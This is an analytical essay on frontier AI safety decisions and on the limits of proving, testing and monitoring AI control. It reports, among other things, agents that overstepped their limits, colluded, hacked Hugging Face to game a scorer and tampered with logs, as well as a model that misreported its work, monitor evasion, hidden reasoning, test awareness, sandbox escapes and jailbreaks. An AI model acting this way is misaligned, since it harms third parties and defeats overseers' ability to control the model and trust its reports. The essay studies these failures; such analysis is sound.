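OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. When tested on a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it also found and used two flaws that were not in the test. In an exercise led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

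In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. When the company confirmed the rating, it had already resumed its biggest training run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its full hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

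OpenAI reported real improvements in Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When people used jailbreaks to request hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July break-in, adding targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

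OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second line of defence, but monitoring had become less dependable. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating thoughts in its visible reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI weighed this against the model's better behaviour and released the model. The framework would also have supported a decision to wait based on the same results.

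### The second pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it stopped because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

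News of the pause came out several days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision hours after a disclosure on 25 September about OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Some found keys that developers use to reach Department of Education data, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. If Radar Digital's count is right, OpenAI had stopped training about five days before the disclosure, so those incidents probably explain the timing of the announcement better than the pause itself.

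OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and barred internet access during training. These were substantial conditions, but OpenAI chose them and decided when it had met them. It reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

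On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had problems with staying within its scope and authorisation, and with how it reported back to users. For example, an agent with these faults might delete files when its user had asked it only to sort them, then say that it had left everything in place.

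The cancellation had a limited commercial cost. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did reach customers, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares its prices with those of its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers expecting a new top model in October waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer.

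OpenAI rated both of its new models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Sol is meant for everyday work and costs a quarter as much as Astra. In August, a possible Critical rating had been a reason to stop some work on an unreleased model, but by November the rating applied to a mass-market product. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards when a model reaches a threshold and doesn't ban the model, but protection now depends entirely on how well those safeguards work.

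### Would the companies have done it anyway?

A commitment changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the Preparedness Framework, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Decision | What the written policy required | What else pushed the same way | Probable outcome without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
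| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards unless staff could rule the danger out | Reputation | Some filters, weaker security |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | No clear requirement | The break-in, legal exposure, reputation | Much the same pause |
| Stricter controls on Astra, 7 August | Safeguards during development, if the model was Critical | The break-in | Weaker controls, no public rating |
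| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | The same | The break-in, a shortage of secure systems | A shorter hold |
| Staged release of GPT-6 Astra, September | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Anthropic's earlier limits on Claude Mythos | A similar release with less testing |
| Second training pause, September | Safeguards during development, if the model was Critical | A failure of containment, pressure from lawmakers | Much the same pause |
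| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Adequate safeguards, in OpenAI's own judgement | Recent incidents, a flawed product | Unclear |
| Release of GPT-6.2, November | Adequate safeguards, in OpenAI's own judgement | Little; competition favoured speed | An earlier release or less testing |

The order of events is evidence that the framework didn't cause the first OpenAI pause. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* places the talk earlier in the week of the Astra announcement. Condon also dates the first pause to July. Early results on Astra might have influenced the slowdown in its last few days, but they can't have started it.

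Almost any company would have done something similar after a break-in. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and to losing customers who let those agents into their own systems. Continuing in the same research environment would have risked another attack within days.

In its account of the break-in, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening safeguards in response to the incident "and, separately," to Astra's capabilities. The monitoring rules help separate the two reasons. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. That rule looks like a response to the break-in, since Sol was one of the models involved. On 7 August, OpenAI added a stricter rule covering every use of Astra with tools and gave the possible Critical rating as the reason.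 The strictest security controls followed from the same finding. The stricter rule and these controls are the best evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did.

OpenAI did less in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with only after-the-fact monitoring. In August, under the same framework, it built monitors that could interrupt a model. Its models had become more capable in those six months, which explains part of the change. But the model that escaped in July had also run without monitoring under that framework, and OpenAI corrected this only after the break-in.

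California's law may have made the framework harder to ignore. The Midas Project had filed a complaint under that law in February, and announcing that a model might be Critical and then carrying on as before would have invited a much stronger complaint. If the law did have this effect, the written commitment still mattered in August, but partly because the state could enforce it.

Computing capacity could have made the pauses less of a sacrifice than they appear. If OpenAI lacked enough secure systems for all its Astra work, some of it had to wait regardless of what executives wanted. A company can also use the chips from a paused run for something else. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during the slowdown. Pressure from staff is harder to trace because OpenAI's August statements do not mention any, but employees who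 worried about the July incident would have had an obvious argument for slowing down.

The cancelled release is the most interesting case because the other explanations are weaker. No outsider had reported a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could have launched it with a warning. But the company had just admitted that its agents overstepped their instructions on government websites, and releasing another agent with that weakness days or weeks later would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about sales. Users would probably also have noticed an agent that ignored limits and misreported its work. The framework does require safeguards against misalignment, so it may have contributed, but OpenAI did not publish the standard it said the model had missed.

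### Costly decisions, made alone

The argument that OpenAI's safety commitments had substance is that it gave up things a company normally wants. It lost weeks of training, accepted a continuing demand on its computing power and withdrew a flagship model, all while trying to overtake a competitor. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative and promoting Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. The federal government was not forcing it to slow down either. Condon reports that in September Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

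OpenAI also disclosed facts that made it look worse, including the gap in its monitoring and Astra's ability to evade the monitors. It paused without waiting for its competitors, something Anthropic had stopped promising to do in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI did not obviously lose its place near the front because of the pauses, but they lasted weeks, and Karnofsky's argument was about pauses that might last years.

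The incidents make these sacrifices weaker evidence of good character, because even a careless company would probably pause after a public break-in, when everyone is watching and a second failure would be ruinous. Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 caused less delay, but Anthropic adopted them when few people would have noticed their absence.

The "Critical" rating can also be read less charitably, as advertising. OpenAI was warning the public that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous, but it was also telling them that the model was extremely capable, and it launched the model with talk of artificial general intelligence. The test results support the rating, but announcing it was not purely a sacrifice for OpenAI.

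Sceptics object mainly that OpenAI made the decisions itself. It rated the model, chose the safeguards, judged them sufficient and picked the dates for restarting, while planning changes to the framework it was applying. It told the White House about the Astra delay voluntarily, according to Axios. It planned to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model, but neither could veto the release. Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, did examine OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, BNN Bloomberg reports. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

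Independent scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to cancel the release but objected to how the company made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process. He pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place, so the company needs evidence that any improvement holds in other situations. This concern also applies to GPT-6.2, which came out seven weeks later.

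Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield saw the decision as one small step and called for enforceable, government-led rules. He thought slowing down was beside the point, and said that the more companies talked about it, the less change followed. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, disagreed about slowing down. He wanted companies to continue research but delay deployment until they had dealt with the risks. He found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

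Outsiders can't tell how hard it was for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model often overstepped its limits, OpenAI could hardly have sold it anyway, but if it did so rarely and would have earned a great deal of money, the company gave up far more for safety. It would help to see the failure rates, the bar OpenAI set before testing, and what its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

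## What can be proved or tested about control of a general AI system

OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release a model it had rated Critical. A company can support that kind of judgement by proving that the system will stay within set limits, by testing it and counting the failures, or by monitoring it in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Each method works for some parts of an AI system, but none yet covers everything a frontier model might do in the open world. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended, and some researchers think developers will never be able to guarantee this.

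### The case that advanced AI can't be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". He begins with the burden of proof, noting that nobody has formally established that people could control an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most tasks, let alone a more intelligent one.

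His main premises are that an overseer would have to understand how the system reaches its decisions, predict what it will do, and verify that it does what people intended, and that nobody can do these things completely for a system more capable than its overseers. For instance, anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play chess as well as the program. An explanation simple enough for a person to follow may leave out much of what produced the decision. The limits on verification come from mathematics, and arguments for them usually start with Rice's theorem.

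Yampolskiy also doubts that full control is a coherent goal. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. If it obeys literally, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible car waits for a safe place. A car that works out why the passenger asked might drive on to a rest stop with a toilet, and one that acts on its own view of his interests might take him to the gym. As the car uses more judgement, the passenger gets better service but decides less. Literal obedience also has a logical problem, since a machine ordered to disobey breaks the order whatever it does.

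The order to disobey shows only that nothing can obey every possible order, which is also true of people and simple machines. Yampolskiy's claim is about full control. Nobody fully controls an aircraft or an employee either, and people accept partial control where failures are rare, limited and correctable. He can answer that if a system is much more capable than people, even one failure might be impossible to correct. That is a serious worry, but it depends on how capable the system is, what it can reach and how it behaves, and no theorem settles those questions. Yampolskiy acknowledges that calling something impossible is "an enormously strong statement".

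### What Rice's theorem proves

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, such as never outputting the password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

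The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no method can decide for every program whether it will finish or run forever.

1. Suppose someone had a perfect finishing checker. Write a program called Contrary that reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite. It runs forever if the answer is "finishes", and finishes if the answer is "runs forever".
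2. Give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker answers about Contrary, Contrary does the reverse, so the checker is wrong. A perfect finishing checker therefore can't exist.
3. Now suppose someone had a perfect safety checker for "never outputs the password". Take any program P and any input. Write a wrapper that runs P on that input, discards everything P outputs, and prints the password once P has finished.
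4. The wrapper prints the password only if P finishes. If the safety checker calls the wrapper unsafe, P finishes; if it calls the wrapper safe, P runs forever.
5. The safety checker would therefore also be a perfect finishing checker, which step 2 ruled out. So a perfect safety checker can't exist either.

The password could be any forbidden output, so the same argument covers other behavioural definitions of safety. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to alignment (behaving as people intend) and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour for every such system over every input. It adds that, by Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to describe such a system leaves some true statements unprovable. An AI could therefore be safe without anyone being able to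 prove it under those rules.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they can write it with the proof in mind. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

A checker can also return "don't know" when it can't prove a program safe. If it approves only the programs it can prove safe, it never approves an unsafe one, but it turns away many safe ones. Programming languages have used checks of this kind for decades.

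Useful properties of a system can sometimes be proved even if part of it is unpredictable. Suppose a model proposes actions, and a short program carries out only those on a list of permitted actions. Proving that the program never carries out an unlisted action doesn't require predicting the model's proposals, so the proof would hold for any model, including a hostile one.

Such a proof makes the system safe only if the model has no other route to the outside world and the listed actions are harmless in every combination. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because reading a file and sending an email may each be harmless but together can leak a secret.

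Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's result but argue that designers could build provably aligned systems out of operations that are themselves provably aligned. They say designers should make alignment part of the architecture instead of trying to add it to a finished model, and should guarantee that every system stops after a finite number of steps. Frontier models are a long way from this, because developers train them by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, without choosing those numbers to make a proof possible.

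If a model's input and running time have fixed limits, Rice's theorem no longer rules out a general test of its behavior, because someone could in principle try every input. But a model that knows 100,000 different tokens and reads only 100 of them at a time has 100,000 to the power of 100 possible inputs, or 1 followed by 500 zeros. A computer would need far more time than the universe has existed to try them all. For a real model, the number of possible inputs is a more practical obstacle than undecidability.

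### Guarantees inside a model of the world

Some researchers want to make proof central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that share three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

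Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 0.2 metres while reacting and 1 metre while braking, and stops after 1.1 seconds. If people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, someone coming towards the robot covers at most 2.2 metres in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever anyone comes within 3.4 metres will therefore always have stopped by the time they touch.

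If someone runs towards the robot at 4 metres per second, they cover 4.4 metres while the robot covers 1.2, so the robot would have to start braking 5.6 metres away. The proof's arithmetic was correct, but its world model was wrong about how fast people move. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution where feasible. If designers allow for someone sprinting at 10 metres per second, the robot must brake whenever anyone comes within 12.2 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move.

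Probabilistic guarantees also depend on the world model. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, nobody can promise an overall risk much below 1%.

The bigger objection is that a specification such as "don't cause harm" is hard to write as a formula, unlike "don't touch a person while moving." The same explanation of a drug's lethal dose from a general assistant may help a nurse prevent an overdose or a murderer cause one. Whether harm follows depends on the reader, so the world model would have to predict how people will act. A narrower rule against giving instructions for making nerve agents would still need a formal definition of an instruction, and a user could collect the pieces over many conversations that each comply with the rule.

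Supporters reply that, by their definition, the world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the setting, and that designers can use several specifications at once when they are unsure which is right. This is convincing for a system that controls a power station, or one whose only output is mathematical proofs for a computer to check, but much less so for an agent that can browse the web, write software and deal with strangers, which is what the leading companies sell. For now, a developer who wants a guarantee has to give up some generality.

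### What a clean test record shows

Most of the evidence about frontier models therefore comes from tests, and a perfect test record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of failing each time someone uses it. If testers run n independent tests, the probability that they see no failures at all is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that probability at 5%:

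(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At that limit, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would cause in 10 million uses |
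|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The real number of failures could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Whether 3,000 failures would be acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 3,000 rude answers. If one failure could kill thousands of people, the company might want less than a 1% chance of any failure in those 10 million uses. That would require a failure rate below about one in a billion, and testers would need 3 billion tests without a failure to show it.

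Nobody runs that many, which helps explain why safety frameworks begin with capability thresholds. If a model can't help make a biological weapon even when experts try hard to get that help from it, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would agree to help. This argument requires less testing, but it stops working once a model crosses the threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did for cyberattacks. After that, the case for safety depends on how the model behaves and how well the safeguards work.

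The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. AISI built an automated monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations and improved it several times, but still treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If a grader catches only half of all failures, 10,000 tests with no detected failures limit the failure rate to 0.06% instead of 0.03%, and the possible failures double to 6,000.

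### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will face later. Ten thousand prompts that reword the same hundred situations may provide little more information than a hundred tests, and a hundred tests without a failure only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

Attackers create a larger gap, because they search for a prompt that works and reuse it instead of picking prompts at random. In December 2025, the UK government reported that AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next. This roughly 40-fold improvement makes casual misuse harder, but the testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. A company that measures a failure rate of 0.03% on ordinary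 requests still knows almost nothing about what happens after someone publishes a jailbreak.

Developers also make some tests unrealistic on purpose. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned off the filters that its products use against hacking. Turning them off helps measure ability, but it can't show how often the product would cause harm with its filters on.

Realistic tests can cause some of the harm they are meant to predict. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, reported in August, the agents acted against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It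 was ready to resume most of the work by 1 October. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, a sealed test environment may reveal too little about how a model behaves in real use.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

A clean record also means less if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes AISI's latest research. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

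Suppose a model fails in 1% of real uses, recognises 96% of tests as tests, and never fails when it recognises one. It then fails 0.04% of tests (4% of 1%), so it has a 67% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it does, testers using the rule of three would estimate with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. Over 10 million real uses, they would expect no more than 30,000 failures, but there would be about 100,000.

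The 96% figure doesn't justify assuming the worst about the model, as the example does, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from a single test. Researchers have to compare behaviour with and without awareness to learn whether it matters. Ifeng reports that OpenAI made one such comparison and found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. So observation does change what some models do, but writing less reasoning doesn't show that they behave better only when watched.

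### How well people can monitor a model

If tests can't establish how a model will behave, a developer can monitor it in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The monitor is usually another AI model, because agents produce far more text than people can read.

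In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations recommended monitoring models' written reasoning. They called it "a new and fragile opportunity" and warned that it might not last. Late that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. Another OpenAI study found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide misconduct there.

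The newer evidence is more discouraging. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to map how oversight might degrade. By December the institute had measurements, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

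One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to Ifeng, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although this was hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The researchers don't know how often models do this in ordinary use.

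AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 made an attempt in the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

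These percentages exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). If it tended to attempt the easier escapes, the 45% also overstates its skill compared with models that tried every time. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The result is a warning about monitors that see only actions, but AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the result doesn't measure how often a released model would try to escape.

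OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes of two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it does write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more unwritten reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. This weakens the reassurance from OpenAI's previous study, which found that control declined with further training.

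Wang and colleagues call the two signs imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This matters for OpenAI's promises because monitorability is, in the researchers' words, "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. If they are right, ordinary progress in AI weakens one of the main arguments that new models are safe.

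Monitoring is still useful. Ifeng reports that AISI expects it to work best when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. Developers can also combine monitors with other safeguards, though this helps less when the same weakness defeats both. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but when the same attacks fool both, 10% get through, as many as with the filter alone.

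### The Hugging Face incident

Many of these assumptions failed together in OpenAI's tests in July 2026. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it described its benchmarks as running in "a highly isolated environment". OpenAI later explained in a technical report that its controls were supposed to prevent unauthorised network activity and let staff see what a model did online. In most tests, the agents were also supposed to work separately.

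The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

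The agents were trying to get a passing score on hacking exercises. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally included some that nobody could solve in the required way, perhaps 30% to 40% by their own estimate. Many agents stuck on these looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They already had what they needed to cheat, but mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected.

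OpenAI's technical control broke down in stages. The agents' isolation failed in May, when they began leaving each other messages and reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some flaws and removed the agents' access, but the leaders handling it did not understand that the agents were cooperating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents were communicating again.

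The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July and ended when Hugging Face cut off access, before OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. The agents then read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own research systems, according to Axios. OpenAI found the cause after an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests. It later quarantined the research model, paused some training and tightened its controls.

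Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers regard this incident as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. That description is fair, since OpenAI neither kept the agents within their limits nor stopped them in time, but the loss was limited because people did end the attack and shut the model down. The incident doesn't support Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible, because several of the failures were ordinary ones that a more careful company could have avoided. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, identify multiple missed chances to catch the activity, beginning in late May.

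The agents' reasoning was readable throughout. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. METR did not assess the safeguards, but it thought the hacking filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the actions. Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning in time in July, and AISI's December findings suggest that future agents may leave less of this evidence.

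METR also found that records can be unreliable. At least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, again to fool the scorer, and about 7% managed to alter parts of them. Every alteration METR found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The three people reviewing the material had too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

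In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It describes an agent that exploited a flaw to copy the program it was meant to recreate and received a high reward for it. Similar cheating became more common during one training run. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and sometimes adopted other agents' goals. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this.

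That cooperation also makes test statistics less reliable, because the rule of three assumes that each use is independent. Here, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. A low average failure rate is not very reassuring if the failures all happen in the same week and build on each other.

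### Provable, testable or neither

A company that says its system is under control may be making any of several claims, and they need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Status today | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| A gate between a model and its tools carries out only listed actions | Provable | A proof about the gate, if the hardware works as described |
| A narrow machine stays within physical limits | Provable inside a world model | A guarantee as good as the assumptions about the world |
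| A model refuses 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests | Testable | An estimate for requests like those in the test |
| A monitor catches known kinds of misconduct | Testable | A detection rate for planted examples, which may not hold for the next model |
| A model behaves equally well when it sees no sign of a test | Partly testable | Comparisons that may miss what the model can detect |
| No attacker will get round the safeguards | Neither | Testers can disprove it but never confirm it |
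| A general agent will never cause severe harm | Neither | No agreed formal specification, and far too few possible tests |

A claim in the bottom two rows can still be true. Yampolskiy's claim belongs in those rows because Rice's theorem doesn't establish, and no experiment could establish, that every advanced AI must escape control. Some claims may move up the table if developers route more of what agents do through small programs they can verify, or find a way to read a model's internal activity that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Developers can also learn from real use after release, which removes the difference between test conditions and actual use. But customers and bystanders then suffer the failures that developers learn from, which is tolerable when the failure is a wrong answer but not when it is a catastrophe.

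Outsiders with access could repeat OpenAI's test of how often GPT-6 Astra refuses jailbroken requests for hacking help. The company's broader claim, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, depends on such results and on how new attackers will behave, how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI could give good reasons for believing this claim, but it couldn't prove it or settle it with any test it was able to run.

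## What rules can achieve when a system cannot be reliably controlled

One argument is that rules about AI are empty until engineers can guarantee how a general AI system will behave, which nobody can do yet. A rule works by giving someone a reason to act differently, but a model's behaviour comes from its training and doesn't change because a legislature or a company has published a rule. On this argument, "the model must never help anyone make a nerve agent" achieves something only if the developer has a technique that makes it true. Otherwise the rule only determines whom to blame afterwards. Developers do train models on written rules, but then the training is what changes the behaviour, and it works imperfectly. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed OpenAI's own Model Spec on 87% of simple test prompts.

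Most rules are addressed to people, so they can have an effect even when a model can't be reliably controlled. Laws about tigers, for example, settle who may keep one, how strong the cage must be and who pays if it gets out. The lack of control is a fair objection to rules about the model's own behaviour, but even those can work. A zookeeper who will go to prison if a tiger bites a visitor, and who can't teach it not to bite, will keep visitors away. Similarly, a developer that can't guarantee the behaviour a rule requires can still comply by not offering the model. An impossible standard therefore amounts to a ban, which may be bad policy but still has an effect.

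### Controlling the model or controlling the company

Rules about AI differ in what someone has to control for them to work.

| Rule | What someone must control | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never gives weapons instructions | The model | Jailbreaks, situations nobody tested |
| An agent takes only approved actions | A gate between the model and its tools | Another route out, harmful combinations of approved actions |
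| The company does not train the model | The company | A competitor that trains one |
| The company does not release the model | The company | Harm during internal use, theft |
| Only named customers get access | The company and its customers | A careless or dishonest customer |
| The company protects the weights | The company | Spies, insiders, a model that can hack |
| The company reports incidents | The company | Incidents nobody notices |
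| The company pays for harm | The company | Harm that is hard to trace or exceeds what the company owns |

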